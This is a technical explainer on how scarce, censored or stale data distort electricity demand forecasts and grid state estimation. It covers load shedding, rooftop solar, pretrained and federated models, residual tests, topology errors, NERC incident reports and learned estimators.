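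Suppose customers want 1,000 MW on a hot afternoon, but the system operator can supply only 800 MW and disconnects some of them. The meters record 800 MW. No reading is missing or wrong, but a model trained on these readings learns that demand was 800 MW. Engineers call the unmet 200 MW suppressed demand. The 800 MW reading is censored, in the statistical sense, because it shows only that demand was at least 800 MW.

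In the table below, demand rises by 50 MW per degree and the grid can supply no more than 800 MW.

| Temperature | True demand | Recorded | Ordinary model | Censored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29°C | 550 MW | 550 MW | 585 MW | 550 MW |
| 32°C | 700 MW | 700 MW | 670 MW | 700 MW |
| 35°C | 850 MW | 800 MW | 755 MW | 850 MW |
| 38°C | 1,000 MW | 800 MW | 840 MW | 1,000 MW |

The ordinary model is the straight line that best fits the recorded values. Its forecast for the hottest day is 160 MW too low. If the utility plans its supply around that forecast, it will have to shed load again, and the next model will train on the resulting low readings.

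A censored model avoids this by handling the two kinds of reading differently. The best-known version, the Tobit model, picks the weights that maximise

Σ (ordinary readings) log f(yᵢ | xᵢ) + Σ (censored readings) log [1 − F(cᵢ | xᵢ)]

For an ordinary reading yᵢ, f is the model's probability density at that value under conditions xᵢ, such as the temperature. For a censored reading, 1 − F is the probability that demand was above the cap cᵢ. In the table, a line through the two ordinary readings, 550 and 700 MW, also puts demand on the other two days above 800 MW, so fitting the model produces that line.

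Records of electric car charging have the same problem, because a full charging station cannot record the drivers who gave up. *Mind the Gap* (2023) compared the two approaches on charging data. Where much of the record was censored, the ordinary model reproduced the observed level and the censored model predicted higher demand. A cruder method is to delete the affected hours or replace them with the average of unaffected ones. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) argues that this fails when many readings are censored. On a rationed grid, deletion would also remove the hottest days, which the utility most needs to forecast.

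The censored model extrapolates from days with enough supply, so it has little data on hot-weather demand if the utility sheds load on every hot day. It also works only if the censored readings can be identified. In Nigeria, load shedding accounts for about 60% of outages and rarely follows a precise timetable, according to the Energy for Growth Hub. Without a log of the cuts, a reading of 800 MW could reflect either a shortage or low demand on a mild day.

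Brief power cuts on a well-measured grid are much easier to correct for. *Estimated hourly electricity demand profiles for each county*, a US dataset, covers several such events, including about two hours of load shedding in California in August 2020. It replaces the affected hours with estimates based on how the grid operator's forecasts related to actual load in normal hours. This works because the operator already had a forecast based on mostly unrationed demand.

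### Estimates from rationed grids

In Nigeria, supply limits recorded electricity use most of the time. Vanguard reports that in February 2026 power plants received less than 43% of the gas they needed, and that the system operator said its allocations to distribution companies reflected the reduced supply.

Oluwole (2023), in *Nigeria National Electricity Demand Timeseries [2016]*, estimated how much electricity Nigerians would have used without power cuts. The estimate used hourly data from five utilities that take 53.5% of the grid's output. A model filled the gaps left by power cuts with likely values based on the readings before and after. The estimated national peak was 8.0 GW, compared with a recorded peak of 4.8 GW, and 51.5% of the energy customers wanted went unserved. The dataset's average validation error of 5.8% applies to the reconstruction of what the grid supplied. Nobody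 has measured the demand behind the 8.0 GW figure, so its error is unknown.

A second approach is to estimate demand from people's habits and appliances instead of the grid's records. *A bottom up weather sensitive residential demand model* (2020) used a survey of how Nigerians spend their time, together with weather data, to estimate household demand alone at 3,829 to 6,605 MW. The model came within 6% of measured use in a small metering trial, but its national range is still wide.

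Suppressed demand is hard to forecast partly because it can change. About 4,901 MW typically reaches Nigerian consumers, and private generators meet most of the remaining demand, according to UNDP's *Why Nigeria's Energy Reforms Matter*. How many generator owners would return to the grid depends on its price and reliability. The definition of demand can also affect a forecast more than the choice of model does. Economic Consulting Associates' *Coping with load shedding when forecasting power demand* (2020) cites a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which planning for moderate access to electricity required more than five times the 2030 capacity predicted by a regression on economic output.

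Guidelines from India's Central Electricity Authority, CEA (2023), require "unrestricted" forecasts, which add back the demand lost to load shedding and outages. Utilities may struggle to comply. A consultant told Energy Connects, in *India to Revamp Power Demand Forecasting for Better Planning*, that state utilities lack historical data and often rely on "spreadsheets and gut feeling". By contrast, Abbas (2021) found that planners at Pakistan's national grid company assumed sales equalled demand.

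In *Systematic Development of Short-Term Load Forecasting Models for the Electric Power Utilities* (2021), Mir, Khan and colleagues trained a neural network on hourly load from the utility in Islamabad, Pakistan, between 2015 and 2019. Its average error was 2.9%, compared with 3.6% for linear regression. The error was highest in June, which the researchers attribute to unscheduled load shedding and floods, but they could not obtain data on the energy that customers went without.

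The 2.9% error is measured against recorded load. In the example above, a model that correctly forecast 1,000 MW of demand would have a 25% error, because the meters recorded only 800 MW. A model that had learned to predict the rationed load would have no error. A low error on a rationed grid therefore does not show that a model can forecast demand.

Operators of a grid with planned power cuts need to forecast both how much power will flow during the cuts and how much customers would use without them. The difference is the amount to shed. *A new load forecasting model considering planned load shedding effect* (2019) estimates both, but tests its method on only one feeder (a local distribution line) in Najaf, Iraq.

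### Rooftop solar looks like lower demand

Most rooftop solar panels have no meter that the system operator can read. If homes on a feeder use 10 MW and their panels produce 6 MW, the substation supplies only the difference, 4 MW, called the net load:

net load = consumption − rooftop generation

If customers use 10 MW and their rooftop panels generate 6 MW, the net load on the grid is 4 MW. If a cloud cuts rooftop generation to 2 MW, the net load doubles to 8 MW, even though customers are using no more electricity. A model that has only past net load cannot distinguish changes in demand from changes in solar generation.

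*Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) compared two neural networks on hourly data from homes in Houston, with simulated solar output added to some of them. One network used only past net load, and its errors were largest around noon and when solar output changed quickly. The other also used past solar output, a simple forecast of it, and a marker for whether a home had panels. This extra information reduced those errors.

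A utility may know only the total capacity of the solar panels its customers have registered. In a test on California's grid, *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) added this figure to a forecasting model and found only marginal gains. Capacity is the most the panels could produce, but the forecast depends on their actual output, which changes with cloud cover.

A utility without a register of rooftop solar could estimate its capacity, though not its output, from satellite images. *Retrieval-Guided Photovoltaic Inventory Estimation from Satellite Imagery for Distribution Grid Planning* (2026) does this, then simulates how counting errors change a feeder's net load over a day. To estimate output, *Behind-the-Meter Photovoltaic Visibility from Net Smart Meters* (2026) combines each home's net meter reading with sunlight, the sun's position and temperature. The study keeps the last 183 days for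 testing, and tests homes that were in the training data separately from homes that were not. A utility should insist on testing with homes outside the training data, since it will have direct solar measurements from only a few homes and will need estimates for all the others.

Batteries complicate the record further because they store solar power at noon and release it in the evening. *Consumer to Prosumer* (Christakis, 2026) simulated one home with and without solar panels and a battery. The forecast error was 6.5% for the home without the equipment and 18.2% for the net load of the home with it. This comparison overstates the problem for the grid. The equipment cut the home's evening peak from 5.50 kW to 1.63 kW, so a similar error in kilowatts is a much larger percentage.

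India's demand records now miss both the demand that the grid fails to meet during load shedding and the demand that customers meet themselves with rooftop solar. Ember's *Plugging storage into India's rooftop solar revolution* (2026) reports that rooftop solar is growing rapidly and lowering daytime demand. The national projections in CEA's *20th EPS Report* (2022) leave out the demand that rooftop solar meets and list it separately.

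### New loads have no past

A data centre can add hundreds of megawatts of demand at one point on the grid. Before it opens, the utility has no readings from it, only the connection size the developer requested. Once the site is running steadily, a model that uses yesterday's load will adjust to the new demand within days. The risk of a wrong forecast is greatest while the site is filling with equipment, and in plans made months ahead.

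Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, serves about 5 GW of data centres, or 15–20% of its system's demand, according to *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026). Outside summer, demand from these sites changes little with temperature, so a model that simply scaled up the old demand pattern to account for growth would exaggerate the effect of a cold day. The growth has also left less spare capacity on the lines, which makes it harder to take one out of service for maintenance. Dominion's planners had used a single peak forecast for each month, which led them to refuse maintenance that the grid could have tolerated. The study replaces the single forecast with scenarios at finer time steps. Scenarios are a reasonable choice here because no statistical method can estimate a new customer's demand pattern without data on it.

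### Transfer learning: borrowing another place's records

Transfer learning first trains a model on plentiful data from elsewhere, then adjusts it with the few local records available. The model can learn general patterns from the larger dataset, such as solar output rising in the morning and offices emptying at weekends.

In *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting*, Abdullah and Faruk (2026) trained a neural network to forecast solar output, using 148,537 hourly readings from Alice Springs in Australia, and then adjusted it for a 10 kW rooftop system in Bangladesh. To imitate load shedding, they deleted hours from the Bangladeshi training data, including up to about a third of afternoon hours. With one month of local data, the transferred model's typical error was 0.503 kW, compared with 0.659 kW for a network trained only on that month. The locally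 trained network was slightly less accurate than a forecast that simply repeated the previous day's output. With three months of local data, the error was 0.421 kW for the transferred model and 0.488 kW for the locally trained one.

The outage pattern came from Bangladeshi statistics, but the solar output was simulated from weather data, and the test month had no gaps. With three months of data, the transferred model's 90% prediction intervals contained the actual output 94.3% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the local model. Between 7 and 9 in the morning, however, when solar output is rising, the transferred model's coverage was only 70–80%, below the local model's 87–90%. The patterns it learned from Australian desert data may not apply to winter mornings in Bangladesh.

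Experiments on demand forecasting also suggest that a few weeks of local data are not enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* (2026) transferred a model from one building to another. The average error, on the study's own scale, was about 0.40 with either two weeks or one month of local data, 0.163 with three months, and 0.053 with the full record. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) first trained its models on synthetic household profiles. This clearly reduced the error when the models had two months of real data, but with 12 months it helped less and sometimes slightly increased the error. Data from other buildings and synthetic profiles are useful in a utility's first year of measurement, but after that its own records are likely to be better.

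### Pretrained models with little or no local training

Pretrained time-series models are large models trained on billions of readings from many fields, such as weather, sales and traffic. A utility can give such a model its recent load and get a forecast without training the model on local data. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) tested five such models on day-ahead demand in ERCOT's zones in Texas. They then gave the models increasing shares of a year's local data. The table compares TimesFM, a pretrained model from Google, with an LSTM, a standard neural network trained only on the local data. Errors are percentages of peak load.

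| Local training data | TimesFM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | – |
| 20% of a year | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 60% of a year | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Full year | 2.8% | 3.8% |

The other pretrained models had errors of 8.9–12.3% with no local training, and Za'ter and Hodge judge all of these results too poor for operational use. They also write that pretrained models with 20% of the data often beat conventional networks with all of it. Their results do not support this, because the LSTM's error with a full year of data (3.8%) was well below TimesFM's with a fifth of it (5.1%). With equal amounts of data, however, the pretrained model was always better, and its advantage was largest when data were scarce.

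A newer test found much better results for models with no local training. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, used five years of hourly data from each of three North American grids. Without local training, Amazon's Chronos-2 forecast demand a day ahead with errors of 2.7–3.4% of actual load. The best locally trained model, TimesNet, had errors of 3.1–4.0% after training on about three and a half years of data. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) found similar results across 54 energy datasets, where pretrained models that also used weather and calendar data did best overall without local training.

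One likely reason for the difference from Texas is how much history the models received. Za'ter and Hodge gave their models roughly two days of readings before each forecast. Kaljevic and colleagues tried lengths from 256 hours up to each model's limit and used the length with the lowest error. For Chronos-2, the limit is 8,192 hours, or more than 11 months. A model that needs no local training may therefore still need most of a year of local readings. The locally trained models received only the week of readings before each forecast, which also favoured Chronos-2.

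Poor weather forecasts can cancel the benefit of giving a model information about the next day. Kaljevic and colleagues gave the models the next day's temperatures and, for California, the next day's wind and solar output, then added random errors to these values. With perfect values, untrained Chronos-2 had an error of 2.47% in California. When the added errors were as large as those of a simple statistical forecast, the model's error rose to 3.25%, worse than its 2.72% with no information about the next day. TimesNet's error rose only from 2.40% to 2.50%. Real weather forecast errors last for hours instead of varying randomly from one hour to the next, so the exact figures may not hold in practice. But a utility with poor weather forecasts should check whether its model does better without them.

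All of these demand tests used rich datasets, and the Texas study only imitated scarcity by withholding records, so they don't show how the models would perform in Lagos or Lahore. Pretraining also doesn't correct for suppressed demand. If recent readings stop at 800 MW every afternoon, the model will probably forecast the same limit, even if customers would have used more.

### Weather records where there are no weather stations

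Demand forecasts need past weather as well as past load. For a region with few weather stations, a utility can use a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a weather model to produce an hourly history for every location. Mir and colleagues did this for Islamabad, where the meteorological department could provide only daily averages and extremes, and parts of the utility's territory had no station. They averaged reanalysis temperatures from eight cities to create one synthetic weather station.

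This remedy has the most convincing test of those covered here, because the utility was real and its local data were actually missing. However, the test used reconstructed past weather. In daily operation the model would rely on weather forecasts, which have their own errors, so its error would probably be higher than 2.9%.

### Federated learning: sharing a model instead of data

Sometimes enough records exist, but they are held by several companies that are unwilling or not allowed to share them. Federated learning trains one model on all the records without moving them. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) describes the procedure. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the trained copy to a central server. The server combines the copies and sends the result back for another round of training, and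 this repeats until the model stops improving.

A common way to combine the copies is to average their weights in proportion to each participant's number of records. If a utility with 900 days of data gets a weight of 0.6 for temperature, and one with 100 days gets 0.2, the shared weight is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. This is nearly right for the large utility but badly wrong for the small one, which joined because it lacked data. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026) addresses such differences in load between participants by choosing a better starting point for the shared model. Each utility can also adjust the shared model to its own customers afterwards, as in transfer learning.

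The paper on microgrids argues for federated learning on privacy grounds, because the consumption of homes and businesses can reveal when someone leaves for work. But if neighbouring utilities all ration electricity and their records are capped at the available supply, a shared model will learn to predict that capped consumption rather than demand.

### When conditions change

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the training data. When it does not, the problem is called distribution shift. The inputs may fall outside the recorded range, as in a heatwave hotter than any before it. Or the inputs may be familiar but their relationship to demand may have changed, as when a sunny 30°C day brings less net load than it did before customers installed solar panels.

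When the COVID-19 lockdowns closed offices and factories and kept people at home, weekday electricity demand stopped following its usual pattern. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* reports that Snohomish County Public Utility District, which serves Boeing factories and just over 800,000 people in Washington State, missed its energy targets when the lockdowns began. The paper does not quantify the error, but it describes how the uncertainty made work harder for the staff who forecast demand and trade energy.

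The same paper describes backcasting, a way to measure such a shift. The utility reruns its old model for past days, using the weather that actually occurred. This removes errors in the weather forecast as a cause, so a persistent gap between the result and the recorded load suggests that customers' behaviour has changed.

On a rationed grid, an improvement in supply can also cause a shift. If a new power plant ends the shortage in the first example, load on a 38°C day will rise from 800 to 1,000 MW. A model trained during the shortage would forecast 840 MW, so the system operator could again have too little capacity ready, even though there would now be enough power plants to meet the demand.

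## How does a control room get a false picture of its grid?

The state estimator uses meter readings to estimate the grid's current voltages and flows. Nobody can check this estimate directly, because the only evidence of the true values comes from the same imperfect meters. A forecast is easier to check, because staff can compare it with what happened once the day is over. Contingency analysis and dispatch both start from the state estimate, which can be wrong because of the readings or because the software has the wrong model of the network.

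### Weighing the readings

Most control rooms use a method called weighted least squares. It chooses the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

The state x consists of the voltage and phase angle at every bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect). The phase angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. These values determine all the flows. A grid with 118 buses has 235 unknowns: 118 voltages and 117 angles, since the reference bus has an angle of zero by definition.

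Here zᵢ is the reading of meter i, and hᵢ(x) is what that meter would read if the state were x, according to the power flow equations and the topology. The difference between them is the residual. The meter's typical error is σᵢ, so dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight. Because the equations are nonlinear, the program starts from a guess and improves it step by step until the guess stops changing. If the guess never settles, the estimator has failed to converge, and the control room gets no estimate.

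This method finds the most likely state if meter errors follow a bell curve of known width. *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) points out that a stuck meter breaks that assumption, but that the program still gives the meter's readings the usual weight. Engineers therefore test the result for bad readings.

### How residuals reveal a bad reading

Suppose three meters measure the power flow on the same line, each with a typical error of 2 MW, and they read 100, 102 and 60 MW. The meters have equal weights, so the least-squares estimate is the average of the readings, 87.3 MW. The table shows what happens with three meters, two or one.

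| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 102 and 60 MW | 87.3 MW | 12.7, 14.7 and −27.3 MW | 281 | The third meter stands out |
| 100 and 60 MW | 80 MW | 20 and −20 MW | 200 | A conflict, but no sign of its source |
| 60 MW | 60 MW | 0 MW | 0 | No test is possible |

In the chi-squared test, three working meters would give a J above 6 only 5% of the time, so a value of 281 means that something is wrong. To find the bad reading, the program divides each residual by its normal size and picks the largest result. It removes that reading, 60 MW, and solves again. The new estimate is 101 MW, the two remaining residuals are 1 MW each, and J drops to 0.5.

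The program removes only one reading at a time because a bad reading makes good ones look bad too. In the first solution, the two working meters had residuals of more than 12 MW, six times their typical error.

With two meters, J is still far too high, but the residuals are equally large, so the program can't tell which meter is wrong. With one meter, the estimate equals the reading, so the fit is perfect even if the meter is wrong by 40 MW. If n equally trusted meters measure the same quantity and one is wrong, its residual is only 1 − 1/n of its error, or two-thirds with three meters, half with two, and zero with one. Sparse data therefore not only leave out information but also make errors in the remaining measurements harder or impossible to detect.

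A second meter on the same line can expose a bad reading. So can meters on the other lines connected to the same substation, because the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it. Such cross-checks are common in a well-measured transmission grid but rare in a street-level network.

Some errors escape these cross-checks. If engineers had wrongly set the third meter's typical error to 0.5 MW, that meter would have 16 times the weight of each of the others, and the first estimate would be 64.6 MW, close to the faulty reading. A meter's position in the network can give it similar influence. Jolotia and Pareek note that a gross error at such a "leverage point" pulls the estimate towards itself and goes undetected. An attacker who changes several readings in a consistent way can also pass these tests.

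Timing also causes errors, because SCADA collects readings over several seconds but the estimator treats them as simultaneous. This hardly matters while flows are steady. *Test for Non-Synchronized Errors of State Estimation Using Real Data*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, used measurements from part of the North American grid and found that the error grew rapidly when the grid began to oscillate. The estimate is therefore least accurate during a disturbance, when operators need it most.

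### Enough readings, but in the wrong places

Whether a grid is observable depends on where readings are taken as well as how many there are. A second meter on one line does not measure the flow on another. Jolotia and Pareek removed readings at random from simulated grids and ran the estimator on 100 cases at each level of removal. On the 118-bus grid, the estimator always found a solution when at least 75% of the readings remained. It never found one when half remained, although that left 362 readings for 235 unknowns.

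Rounding in the arithmetic sometimes lets an estimator return an answer for an unobservable grid. In one test, researchers removed every reading at one bus of a 33-bus feeder, a local line that branches like a tree. This made the grid unobservable, but the program still produced angles, which were less accurate than each bus's historical average. The bad-data tests did not reveal the problem. A standard measure of how close the equations are to having no unique solution can reveal it. That measure stayed below 10¹³ in every observable case and exceeded 10³² in every unobservable one.

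### Good meters, wrong topology

The function hᵢ(x) depends on which lines are in service, so an error in a recorded switch position changes the reading the program calculates for every nearby meter. Suppose two parallel lines carry 100 MW each, and a faulty signal shows the second line as open. The program then calculates that the first line carries all 200 MW, but the meter on that line reads 100 MW. The residual test treats any mismatch as a meter error, so the program may discard the correct reading and report 200 MW on the first line.

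This false overload would at least attract attention. The opposite error, in which the second line has tripped but still appears to be in service, is more dangerous because contingency analysis then relies on a line that cannot carry power.

Topology changes often enough for this to matter. Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues examined 360 snapshots from a utility in the eastern United States in *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025). The snapshots were taken half an hour apart during the same hour of each day for six months. The number of lines and transformers in service changed by about two on average from one snapshot to the next.

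A system operator usually learns of changes to its own switches within seconds. It knows much less about neighbouring grids, which it must also model because a failure there can overload its own lines. Neighbouring control rooms exchange live readings over data links, but each maintains its own model of the other's network. NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) describes how several companies' state estimators stopped working after a neighbour changed its network and the change did not reach their models. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid and publishes anonymous accounts of incidents.) The companies received correct readings with a "good" quality flag, but the readings did not match the network in their software.

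Staff telephoned the neighbours to ask what had changed. Some deleted the readings that did not fit, gave external readings less weight, or set limits to reject absurd values. Others froze the external data at the last good solution until they had corrected the model. Freezing gets the estimator working again but deliberately feeds it stale data, so it is safe only while the neighbouring grid stays roughly the same. For the longer term, NERC advises companies to announce new and removed equipment early enough for their neighbours to update their models. It also recommends modelling an external area either in detail with plenty of live data or with very little live data, because a detailed model with few readings leads to errors.

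### Stand-in readings on local networks

Low-voltage networks rarely have enough meters for least squares to work. Engineers fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, a form of imputation. These estimates enter the calculation as if they were readings, but with a large σᵢ so that they carry little weight.

*Coupling Scenario-Based Grid Simulations with State Estimation* (Zimmermann, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of estimating customers' demand without real readings in German networks. The crudest takes a standard household's demand at each time of day and scales it by the customer's annual consumption. The study gives these values a typical error of 40%, compared with 1.7% for real readings. Standard profiles leave out electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels, the devices that overload local networks, so the estimates are least accurate when a network is overloaded.

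A single meter at the street's transformer helps a great deal. If the transformer supplies 60 kW and the homes with smart meters use 12 kW, the other homes must be using 48 kW. The program divides that 48 kW among them in proportion to their annual consumption, so a home that accounts for 2.5% of the unmetered total gets 1.2 kW. If that home is charging a car at 11 kW, the estimate for the home is far too low, but the total for the street is right.

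This was tested on two simulated networks, with smart meters at about 15% of connection points, during periods when equipment was overloaded or voltage was outside its limits. With small transformers and thin cables, the median voltage error without a transformer meter was 24.8% in the rural network and 6.0% in the urban one. With the meter, the errors were 1.4% and 0.5%. Voltage in Europe is normally allowed to deviate by about 10%, so an estimate that is off by 24.8% is useless for finding violations. Adding smart meters would not solve the problem, because each one corrects the figure for a single home and leaves the total for the rest wrong. A utility with a small budget should therefore meter its transformers first.

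These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The smart meters in the test were at the points with the highest demand at that moment, which a utility cannot know in advance. The study also assumes a fresh reading every 15 minutes, whereas *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (Elsherif, Azimian and Pal, 2026) describes delays of several hours. Zimmermann and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one meter at the transformer was not enough to meet a stricter accuracy target of 0.5% in five of six German test networks.

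Pseudo-measurements make a network observable, but they do little to expose a bad meter. In the example with one line and one meter, suppose a load profile suggests a flow of 100 MW, with a typical error of 40 MW, and the meter reads 60 MW. The estimate is then 60.1 MW and J is about 1, well below the alarm level of 3.8 for two readings. If the true flow is 101 MW, the estimate is 41 MW too low but still passes the test.

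### When the estimator fails visibly

Two incidents on the North American grid show how differently a control room can lose its picture of the grid. Both involved conventional software. The first appears in NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters*, published in November 2020. (ICCP is the protocol that control rooms use to exchange data.)

The company received its neighbours' data through a primary and a backup group of servers. The state estimator received a signal that data from the primary were suspect, so it switched to the backup. The backup's database was corrupt. Its index had shifted, so values arrived under the wrong names. Hundreds of switches in neighbouring networks appeared to change position at once, and many measured values changed with them.

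Then the backup also became suspect. The software was set to use the primary if every source was suspect, so it switched back, and the same hundreds of points changed again. The false switch positions had cut two areas off from the rest of the grid in the estimator's model. The estimator could not find a valid solution, and contingency analysis stopped too.

The operators knew at once that they had a problem, and they had other tools:

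- SCADA still displayed the company's own grid, and operators could still control equipment through it.
- They asked their reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grids of several companies, to watch for dangerous contingencies on their behalf.
- They used a backup program to assess the grid themselves. It works with line outage distribution factors, the share of a failed line's flow that would move to each other line, such as the one-half in the first section's example.

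Meanwhile, support staff blocked updates from some neighbours and manually set their switches to closed in the model, which removed the two false islands. Restarting the backup servers corrected the database, and the estimator recovered. The incident did not affect any transmission equipment. Nobody found out how the database had become corrupt.

The second data source was supposed to make the system more reliable, but when two sources disagree, it isn't obvious which one is wrong. The estimator chose between them based on whether each had been flagged as suspect, and the flags did not identify the corrupt source in time. NERC recommends a display that shows the value from every source beside the state estimator's result and highlights any differences. It also advises companies to practise cutting off a neighbour's data feed before they need to do it in an emergency.

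NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes an earlier case in which an estimator failed for 37 minutes. Operators again had SCADA, could still shed load if necessary, and confirmed that their reliability coordinator's estimator was working. Losing an estimator is serious, and it contributed to the 2003 blackout in North America, but operators who know about the loss can use other tools.

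### When the estimator keeps solving

The second incident gave operators no such warning. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* dates its report on the case to April 2022. After a company installed an updated model of its network, a software fault allowed the state estimator to keep solving with power readings that had stopped updating. Contingency analysis then used the results, which reflected out-of-date conditions on the grid. NERC calls the outcome a "questionable solution".

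Residual tests are poorly suited to this fault because they compare readings with one another without checking their age. If three meters freeze at 100, 102 and 101 MW while the real flow climbs to 140 MW, the estimate stays at 101 MW and no residual exceeds 1 MW. The test eventually catches a single frozen meter because its residual grows as the other readings change, but the residuals are smaller when more meters freeze together.

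*NERC Lessons Learned*, a presentation to PJM's members (Hatch, 2022), lists the corrections. The vendor supplied a workaround, and the company built a copy of its live system to test new models before operators depend on them. The company also added alerts for measured values that have not updated for 15 minutes and switch positions that have not updated for an hour. Hatch mentions no substitute for the estimate while the fault lasted. Operators could have turned to the reliability coordinator or a backup program, as the first company did, only after they knew the estimate was wrong.

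Even with the new alerts, a dispatch program that runs every five minutes, like ERCOT's, could run three times on a frozen reading before the 15-minute alert appears. A shorter limit would catch frozen readings sooner but produce more false alarms from slow data links.

The second company's position was more dangerous than the first's, even though less of its software had stopped, because its screen still showed a plausible answer, as happens with a single stale reading. A control room should therefore prefer an estimator that stops when its data are inadequate to one that produces a result regardless, as learned estimators usually do.

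### Estimators that learn from examples

A learned state estimator is a model trained on examples of readings paired with the state of the grid. Engineers usually create the examples by simulating the grid under different loads. The model learns how voltages at unmeasured buses tend to relate to those at measured ones, so it can estimate the whole state from too few readings for least squares. It is also fast because it does not refine a guess step by step.

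An ordinary neural network learns these relationships for one topology. A graph neural network also receives the topology as an input. It keeps a list of numbers for each bus and repeatedly updates them:

new numbers for bus i = f(current numbers for bus i, weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers)

Training sets the weights and the function f. One update gives each bus information from adjacent buses, and three updates give it information from up to three lines away. If a line opens, the buses at its ends stop exchanging information, and the neural network can apply the same weights to the new layout.

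Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, count 792 publications on graph-based learning for power grids, 356 of them from 2025 alone, but find little deployment on real grids. For state estimation, they say the main open challenge is guaranteeing good results despite topology errors, bad data and distribution shift.

### Tests with few or missing sensors

In simulation, learned estimators can work with far fewer sensors than conventional ones. Elsherif and colleagues compared the two on a model of a real 240-node distribution system in the US Midwest. The conventional estimator needed synchronised sensors at 113 locations to make the system observable. The neural networks used eight, and in daytime conditions their typical voltage error was 0.018%, compared with 0.015% for the conventional method.

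Moshtagh and colleagues built a graph neural network to estimate voltages on transmission grids from phasor measurement units, which are sensors with synchronised clocks that report many times a second. For a bus without a sensor, the model uses a range of likely values, taken from past data and refined in training. With sensors at 11 buses of a 118-bus grid, its typical voltage error was 0.018%, compared with 0.161% for an ordinary neural network using the same sensors. Least squares had an error of 0.270% with sensors at 32 buses, the fewest that make the grid observable. On a 2,000-bus Texas test system, the graph neural network's error was 0.093% and the ordinary network's was 0.180%. When the researchers switched off sensors on the 118-bus grid, the graph neural network's average error rose after the first loss and then almost levelled off.

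To protect against bad readings, a filter replaces any reading outside the range in the model's training data with the average from that data. This works for a broken sensor, but in an emergency a correct reading may also be outside that range, and the filter would replace it with a normal value.

*Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) reports a less favourable result for graph networks, based on a simulated year of operation on five German distribution grids with frequent switching. The share of measured points varied from 10% to 100%. The graph networks consistently beat an ordinary neural network only above 60% coverage on a 99-bus grid, 70% on a 144-bus grid and 80% on a 248-bus grid. With 20% coverage, a standard graph network was worse than the ordinary neural network on all five grids. When most of a bus's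 neighbours have no sensor, the graph network gets little useful information from them.

Two differences between the studies could explain this. Moshtagh and colleagues gave their network likely values for the unmeasured buses instead of leaving them blank. They also trained their ordinary network on a single topology, whereas Yaniv and colleagues trained theirs on data that included switching. Real distribution networks have far less than 60% coverage, so a utility should test a graph network against a simpler model before choosing it.

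### Tests with a changed topology

Switching can make a learned estimator much less accurate. Jolotia and Pareek cite results for TAPINE, a learned estimator with the laws of physics built into its design. After training on feeder layouts that differed by one pair of switch operations, its voltage error was 19 times as large on layouts with two pairs and 35 times as large with three. Its accuracy recovered only after retraining.

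In the tests by Elsherif and colleagues, switching raised the voltage error about five- to sixfold, from 0.015% to between 0.072% and 0.090%, which is still small in absolute terms. A second neural network identified the new layout with more than 99.9% accuracy, and a short round of additional training then reduced the error to about 0.026%. The additional training took less than a minute, compared with 15 to 25 minutes for training from scratch. The method can only recognise the 84 layouts that the feeder's nine switches allow, so it cannot recognise the layout created when a storm brings down a line between two switches.

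Moshtagh and colleagues' graph network needed no retraining. Its errors stayed low with one, two and three lines open, while the ordinary network's rose sharply. It also handled a line opening and a sensor failing together. The researchers' mathematical limit on the error assumes that the graph network's topology input is updated when the grid changes. A control room that received a false switch signal would give the old topology to the graph network, just as it would to least squares.

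Another approach is to learn only what switching leaves unchanged. *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* (2026) describes an estimator that learns the patterns of customers' loads from data and uses a physical model for the topology. The physical model takes less than two seconds to rebuild after a switch operation, but it still needs the correct switch positions. The estimator beat two kinds of fully learned estimator in all 28 test settings. The fully learned estimators transferred well to new layouts if they used only the total power entering the feeder. When they also used voltage readings, which depend on the route the power takes, they did worse than retrained versions in 27 of 28 comparisons.

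The results of comparisons with least squares often depend on what information each method receives. *Mycelium* (2026) tests one learned model across several distribution networks. In its comparison, least squares received the exact network model and the true switch positions, but the learned model did not. With this information, least squares did well on several industrial and rural networks but found no solution on the urban one.

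### An answer every time

Jolotia and Pareek's own estimator is a newer type that needs no training on grid data. It uses a general model for tables that was pretrained on artificial data. They give the model 500 past sets of readings, with the states that least squares estimated from them, and it predicts the state for the current readings. Faulty readings at six buses multiplied its angle error by 1.8 to 5.0, compared with 2.5 to 12.7 for least squares with bad-data tests. But when every meter worked properly, its angle error was about 1.5 to 2 times that of least squares.

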